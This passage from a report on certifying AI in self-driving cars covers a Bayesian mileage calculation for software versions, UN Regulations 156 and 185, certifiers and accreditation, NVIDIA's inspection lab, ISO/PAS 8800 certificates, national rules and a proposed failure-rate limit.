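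The example starts with version A of a car. The assessor is 90% confident that it is 100 times safer than human drivers, and wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. If n is the number of miles without a death, the confidence is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the 90% prior confidence, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε is a hundredth of that. The result reaches 95% after 69 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million, which uses no prior belief.

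When the company releases version B, the number of new miles needed depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse | New miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt accounts for 19 million miles because the method allows for a worst case in which A is almost perfect and B has exactly the human death rate. Miles driven by A cannot rule this out. Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record for A increases the number of miles B needs, because it makes an almost perfect A more plausible. At 80% confidence, B needs more miles than A did, partly because the assessor's strong initial belief applied only to A.

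The 99% is hard to justify. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that evidence for a reliability claim must come from the same software version, and that data from earlier versions are probably unusable for learned components because nobody can explain how the models work. This seems too strict for common failures, since a team can run both versions on the same 30,000 encounters and count how many outcomes change. But deaths are so rare that no regression test comes close to showing that version B is no worse, so the 99% then rests mostly on the assessor's judgement.

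*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar method to an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, and wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 scenarios. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 from winter raises confidence that the rate is below this limit from 84.4% to 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would raise it by the same amount.

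They chose the 90% partly because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. These figures make the belief plausible, but no calculation derives 90% from them. The researchers leave software updates to future work, although comparing a retrained detector with its predecessor is harder than comparing summer driving with winter driving.

### What the UN rules require

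UN Regulation No. 156 (2021) covers software updates for vehicles in general. Manufacturers need an audited system for managing updates. Before each release, they must determine whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval and, if it does, involve the approval authority. If an over-the-air installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or reach a safe state. These requirements mostly concern the update process, and they set no limit on how many pedestrians a detector with new weights may miss.

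The newer rules for automated driving, including Regulation No. 185, come closer to assessing the vehicle as a whole. The UN's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers need an audited safety management system covering the driving system's full life. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the companion global technical regulation, the safety case must also show that the system can perform the entire driving task, and manufacturers must monitor the vehicles after deployment.

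In March, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This gives manufacturers room to update their cars without waiting for a new official test, but leaves them and the approval authority to judge how much a change matters. A May entry in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) on the draft guidance lists "system updates and thresholds" among the topics, alongside improvements to the guidance, which suggests that the group had not yet settled how large a change must be to invalidate the old evidence.

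## Who issues the certificates, and what has been certified so far?

A carmaker that wants a certificate for its pedestrian detector chooses a private certifier and pays for the assessment. Certifiers include exida and four German inspection companies: TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, DEKRA and SGS-TÜV Saar. Their assessors read the developer's documents, question its engineers, look at test results, and issue a certificate if the evidence meets the standard.

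Private certifiers cannot approve a car for sale. In countries with type approval, an authority such as Germany's KBA or Britain's VCA makes that decision, and the manufacturer pays for that procedure too. The authority usually relies on a technical service, a testing organisation it has appointed. Some private certifiers also serve as technical services.

### Who checks the certifiers?

Companies pay the certifiers that judge them, and a company that expects one certifier to refuse can approach another. The main safeguard is accreditation by national bodies, such as DAkkS in Germany and ANAB in the United States, which examine whether a certifier is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. They repeat these examinations regularly, and the certifier pays for them.

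The rules on independence come from international standards, mainly ISO/IEC 17065 for certifying products and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifying management systems. A certifier must not design, make or sell a product that it certifies, and it must not advise the client on how to build it. Someone who took no part in the evaluation must make the final decision. The certifier may offer general training, as long as the trainers do not work out solutions for a particular company.

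With ISO/PAS 8800, general training can come close to advice. TÜV Rheinland sells audits, product assessments and a two-day workshop on the document, and advertises that it helped develop the document. It also warns customers that "the requirements are not always clearly defined". If that is right, a workshop on interpreting them will give participants a good idea of what the company's auditors accept. This isn't improper, but a certificate then depends partly on how one certifier interprets the document, and another might interpret it differently.

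Companies sometimes confuse accreditation with certification. According to MarkLines' *Geely becomes first global automaker to achieve ISO/PAS 8800 certification*, the Chinese carmaker Geely announced in June 2025 that it had received accreditation from DAkkS. But DAkkS accredits certifiers, not carmakers, and Geely's certificate came from SGS-TÜV Saar, so the announcement probably meant that DAkkS had accredited SGS-TÜV Saar. A buyer should still ask what a certifier's accreditation covers. For example, exida's accreditation did not yet include its scheme for learned components.

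### A chipmaker that inspects its partners' products

Since January 2025, NVIDIA has run an inspection lab for companies that build on its vehicle platform. ANAB accredited the lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. According to NVIDIA, the lab's scope covers ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and several UN regulations, including No. 152 on automatic emergency braking. The first participants were the car-parts maker Continental and Sony's image-sensor business.

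The lab checks whether a partner's product works correctly and safely with NVIDIA's platform. According to an NVIDIA product brief, partners receive an inspection report and a certificate, which they can take to a technical service or an approval authority for the final decision. Thomas Steffens, who heads a certification body at TÜV Rheinland, expects the reports to support his company's certification work, according to NVIDIA.

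The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 defines three types of inspection body by their degree of independence. A Type A body has no part in designing, making, selling or using the items it inspects. A Type B body inspects only for the organisation it belongs to. A Type C body may belong to a company that designs or sells such items, as long as different people do the inspecting and the designing. NVIDIA's announcement does not give the lab's type. Type A seems unlikely, because NVIDIA supplies the computer that the inspected products must work with.

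NVIDIA's engineers know that computer better than any outsider, which helps them find mistakes at the interfaces, such as the broken communication between two chips that made Teslas brake for no reason. But NVIDIA sells more chips when its partners' products reach the market. A failed inspection may also point to a defect in NVIDIA's own hardware or manuals, which the inspectors would have to report against their employer. A certifier who receives one of these reports should therefore treat it as evidence from a supplier and repeat some of the tests. NVIDIA presents the lab as a complement to independent certifiers.

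### Processes, plans and one product

Several companies claim the first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate. In April 2025, MUNIK (2025), an automotive safety company, announced that DEKRA had awarded it the world's first, for its development process. SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025) calls Geely the first car manufacturer with a certificate for its AI safety process, which is compatible with MUNIK's claim. However, Awan (2025), in *First global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI safety certification awarded to Geely*, describes the same certificate as the world's first for AI safety processes, which contradicts MUNIK's claim.

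Awan also reports that SGS-TÜV Saar carried out several assessments during the project, and that a final review confirmed that Geely's process complied with the document. Like any process certificate, Geely's does not cover how well a particular detector performs.

TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first ISO/PAS 8800 certification in August 2026. The certificate covers the management processes at the research and development centre of Dongfeng, a Chinese state-owned carmaker. TÜV Rheinland says that evidence structured according to the standard may also be relevant to type approval and product liability.

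The one product certificate went to Synopsys, which licenses circuit designs to chipmakers. It covers MACsec, a component that encrypts and authenticates data travelling between a vehicle's sensors and computers. According to Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026), customers receive the design with an AI safety analysis, a safety manual, an assurance argument and SGS-TÜV Saar's assessment report. These documents let a carmaker check the component's assumptions against its own vehicle, which it could not do with the certificate alone.

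MACsec does not appear to contain a learned model. If somebody tampers with the camera image of the child on its way to the detector, MACsec can reveal it, and its predictable timing helps the image arrive on time. It does not affect whether the detector then recognises her. The first product certificate under the car industry's AI safety document therefore covers a part of the compute layer that an assessor could specify and test like any other circuit.

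Three other assessments are closer to driving, though they use other standards. In October 2026, TÜV SÜD certified the process by which Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, develops automatic emergency braking. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that an independent audit found that the process complies with ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault. This is the public certificate closest to the pedestrian detector in this report. It covers the development process, and Gasgoo does not report how often the braking function fails.

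The other two concern NVIDIA and come from TÜV Rheinland. One examined NVIDIA's driving software, DRIVE AV, against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems. It covered only the parts of a Level 2 system that do not depend on a particular carmaker. (On the industry's scale, a Level 2 system needs the driver to supervise at all times, a Level 3 system needs the driver to take over on request, and a Level 4 system needs no driver within the conditions it is designed for.) According to NVIDIA, the other assessment covered the safety management planning for its Level 4 system. A good plan sets out which tests the team will run and who will judge them, but the assessor can approve it before there are any results.

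| Holder | Issuer and date | Subject | Layer | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO/PAS 8800** | | | | |
| MUNIK | DEKRA, April 2025 | AI safety development | No single layer | Process |
| Geely | SGS-TÜV Saar, 2025 | AI safety | No single layer | Process |
| Synopsys | SGS-TÜV Saar, 2026 | MACsec data-link protection | Compute | Product |
| Dongfeng | TÜV Rheinland, August 2026 | Management of AI development | No single layer | Process |
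| **Other standards, or none named** | | | | |
| NVIDIA | TÜV Rheinland, by January 2025 | Shared parts of Level 2 driving software | Compute and model, in part | Process and product |
| NVIDIA | TÜV Rheinland, by 2026 | Safety management for a Level 4 system | Whole system | Plan |
| Mobileye | TÜV SÜD, October 2026 | Development of emergency braking | Whole function | Process |

### Has anyone certified a miss rate?

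No public certificate of a trained driving model's measured performance had been found by late November 2026. Such a certificate would state, for example, that a given version of a detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, with 95% confidence, in a given operating domain. One may still exist, because certifiers and carmakers rarely publish assessment reports. SGS's *Neuer Maßstab für KI-Sicherheit* (2026) says that, before Synopsys, companies mostly applied ISO/PAS 8800 to whole AI systems or AI models. It names none of them, and a company can apply the document during development without obtaining a certificate.

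One reason for the gap is that methods are still new. In May 2025, exida described the certification of AI models in vehicles as "being defined". TÜV SÜD says of AI in general that only a few established procedures produce test results that are statistically valid, reproducible and traceable enough for a certifier to use. It made this statement when announcing a partnership with QuantPi, a company that tests AI systems.

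QuantPi's platform is meant to supply such results. It tests a model without access to the weights or training data and reports the model's behaviour with confidence limits. TÜV SÜD accepts these results as evidence in its role as an officially recognised assessor under the EU's machinery rules. The partnership is aimed at robots and other machines, not cars, but the same kind of evidence would suit a pedestrian detector.

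Keeping the training data out of the assessment makes it easier for developers to agree to a test, but the tester then cannot compare the training and test images for leakage. The confidence limits are also of little use unless somebody else has checked the test images and their labels.

Carmakers also have a commercial reason to prefer process certificates. A performance certificate would have to identify the weights, the compiler, the chip and the version of the test set, and it would lapse as soon as the company retrained the network. A certificate for the development process can cover every detector the company builds over several years.

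### What governments demand of the model

Most government rules adopted or proposed in 2026 require the manufacturer to argue that its system is safe, test it, and keep monitoring it. They do not require a measured result before sale, which could fill the gap.

| | Status in November 2026 | Before the car is on the road | Once it is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules | Adopted in June; expected in force in January 2027 | Audited safety management, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads | Monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer |
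| EU type approval | In force | Assessment, tests and approval by an authority | Reporting by the manufacturer |
| China's mandatory standard | Released in August; takes effect in July 2027 | Safety assurance, and tests in simulation, in the field and on roads | Safety assurance throughout the vehicle's life |
| Britain's draft principles | Awaiting a final text and Parliament's approval | Driving equivalent to that of a careful and competent human | The same standard for the fleet |
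| United States | No federal rule specific to automated driving as of March | The manufacturer's own certification | Investigations and recalls |

Reports differ on when the UN rules take effect. Just after the 24 June vote, UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party behind the rules, gave the date as January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. January is more plausible for UN Regulation No. 185, because countries have six months after official notification to object to a new regulation of this type.

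The forum adopted the same requirements under two agreements. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, which lets a car approved in one participating country be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to it, so a German approval would count in Japan but not in China. Those three countries voted to add the requirements to a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals.

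The rules cover fully automated driving in cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, but not driver assistance. If the pedestrian detector only triggers emergency braking in an ordinary car, Regulation No. 152, which uses track tests, applies instead. In a driverless taxi, the same detector is part of the safety case under No. 185.

Neither UN text limits how often the system may fail. The law firm Sidley Austin reviewed the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and found only qualitative requirements, such as that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". No finite number of tests can prove that the system will never cause one, so the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the final amendments to No.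 185 mostly concerned numbering and wording, but they also changed fallback requirements and data recording.

The rules set a general level of safety, requiring the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the manufacturer explain how it determines that level, taking national differences into account.

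This allows manufacturers to set very different limits. Suppose one starts from a human rate of one death in 1 million hours and another from one in 10 million, the two ends of the range quoted earlier, and both allot a tenth of the permitted deaths to missed pedestrians. With the encounter rate and backup radar from the earlier derivation, the first gets a limit of 1 missed pedestrian in 1,000 and the second 1 in 10,000. Both could say that their detector matches a human driver. A competent and careful driver should also do better than the average driver, but nobody has agreed by how much.

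The rules are more specific about what the car may encounter. The draft of No. 185 lists animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists. In May, the working party discussed a proposal to count animals as road users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. Lists like the one in the draft help an assessor choose slices for a test set, but they do not specify how many misses each slice may contain.

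The work continues in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, with end-to-end systems on the agenda, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, published by the international motoring federation FIA, the federation's advocacy director calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

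The European Union has had its own procedure for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022). The approval authority assesses the manufacturer's safety concept and management, and tests the vehicle. UN regulations can also become EU requirements or alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025), so UN Regulation No. 185 could apply alongside the EU regulation or replace parts of it.

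China helped draft the UN requirements and is building on them. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported in June that the national standard would contain more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4. The industry ministry released the standard in August, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver is ready to take over, which matters for the miss-rate limit because the driver counts as a backup. The ministry's summary includes no permitted failure rate.

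Britain's draft Statement of Safety Principles defines what "safe" means under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Its ten principles are based on observable driving behaviour and deliberately include no numerical targets. The industry association techUK supports that choice in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, but asks for more guidance on how to apply the principles. techUK considers "careful and competent" a materially higher standard than the average driver.

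Judging behaviour suits end-to-end models, which may have no separate detector to score. But if a principle specifies no rate, the assessor cannot use it to determine how many streets with parked cars to include in a test, or how many failures to accept.

American manufacturers still certify their own vehicles. Federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley explains, and a flexible safety case doesn't meet that requirement. The firm thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, although the text may still influence them. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which was still a bill as of March. It would expand the federal regulator's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

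### One failure in 10,000 hours

A new project aims to produce the numbers that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (China Radio International, September 2026) reports that China's standards administration has approved the start of work on an international standard for AI safety in vehicles, presumably within ISO. According to the article, Chinese and American experts lead the project together, and specialists from Germany, France, Japan and other countries take part. The standard is meant to cover system architecture, model design, hardware safety and datasets, so it would address the compute, the data pipeline and the model.

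Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, says the main aim is to set quantitative indicators for AI safety and measures to control risk. He cites a maximum failure rate of one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which developers would divide among the AI subsystems and the scenarios they face. Li presents the figure as well known and does not give a source.

He also does not define "incident". At this rate, a million cars that each drive an hour a day would have 100 incidents a day. If each incident killed someone, the cars would be 100 to 1,000 times as deadly as human drivers, so the rate only makes sense for failures that are usually harmless. NVIDIA uses the same rate in its illustrative targets for ghost braking and for camera errors during lane changes.

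Suppose a team gives the pedestrian detector a quarter of the allowance, which is one failure in 40,000 hours. With one encounter every 100 hours, the detector may miss 1 pedestrian in 400. About 1,200 encounters without a miss would show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. That test is feasible, but the limit is 25 times looser than the 1 in 10,000 derived earlier from a tolerable number of deaths. To reach the same level of safety, the team would need a better radar or another reason to expect less harm from each miss.

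Dividing the allowance among scenarios, as Li proposes, would also reveal the conditions in which the detector performs poorly. If dusk makes up 5% of driving and the detector fails only then, one failure in 40,000 hours overall means one in every 2,000 hours of dusk. A separate limit for dusk could rule out that failure rate.

If the published standard contains such limits, certifiers will be able to test models against a number the manufacturer did not choose. International standards typically take about three years to develop, so this is unlikely before 2028 or 2029.
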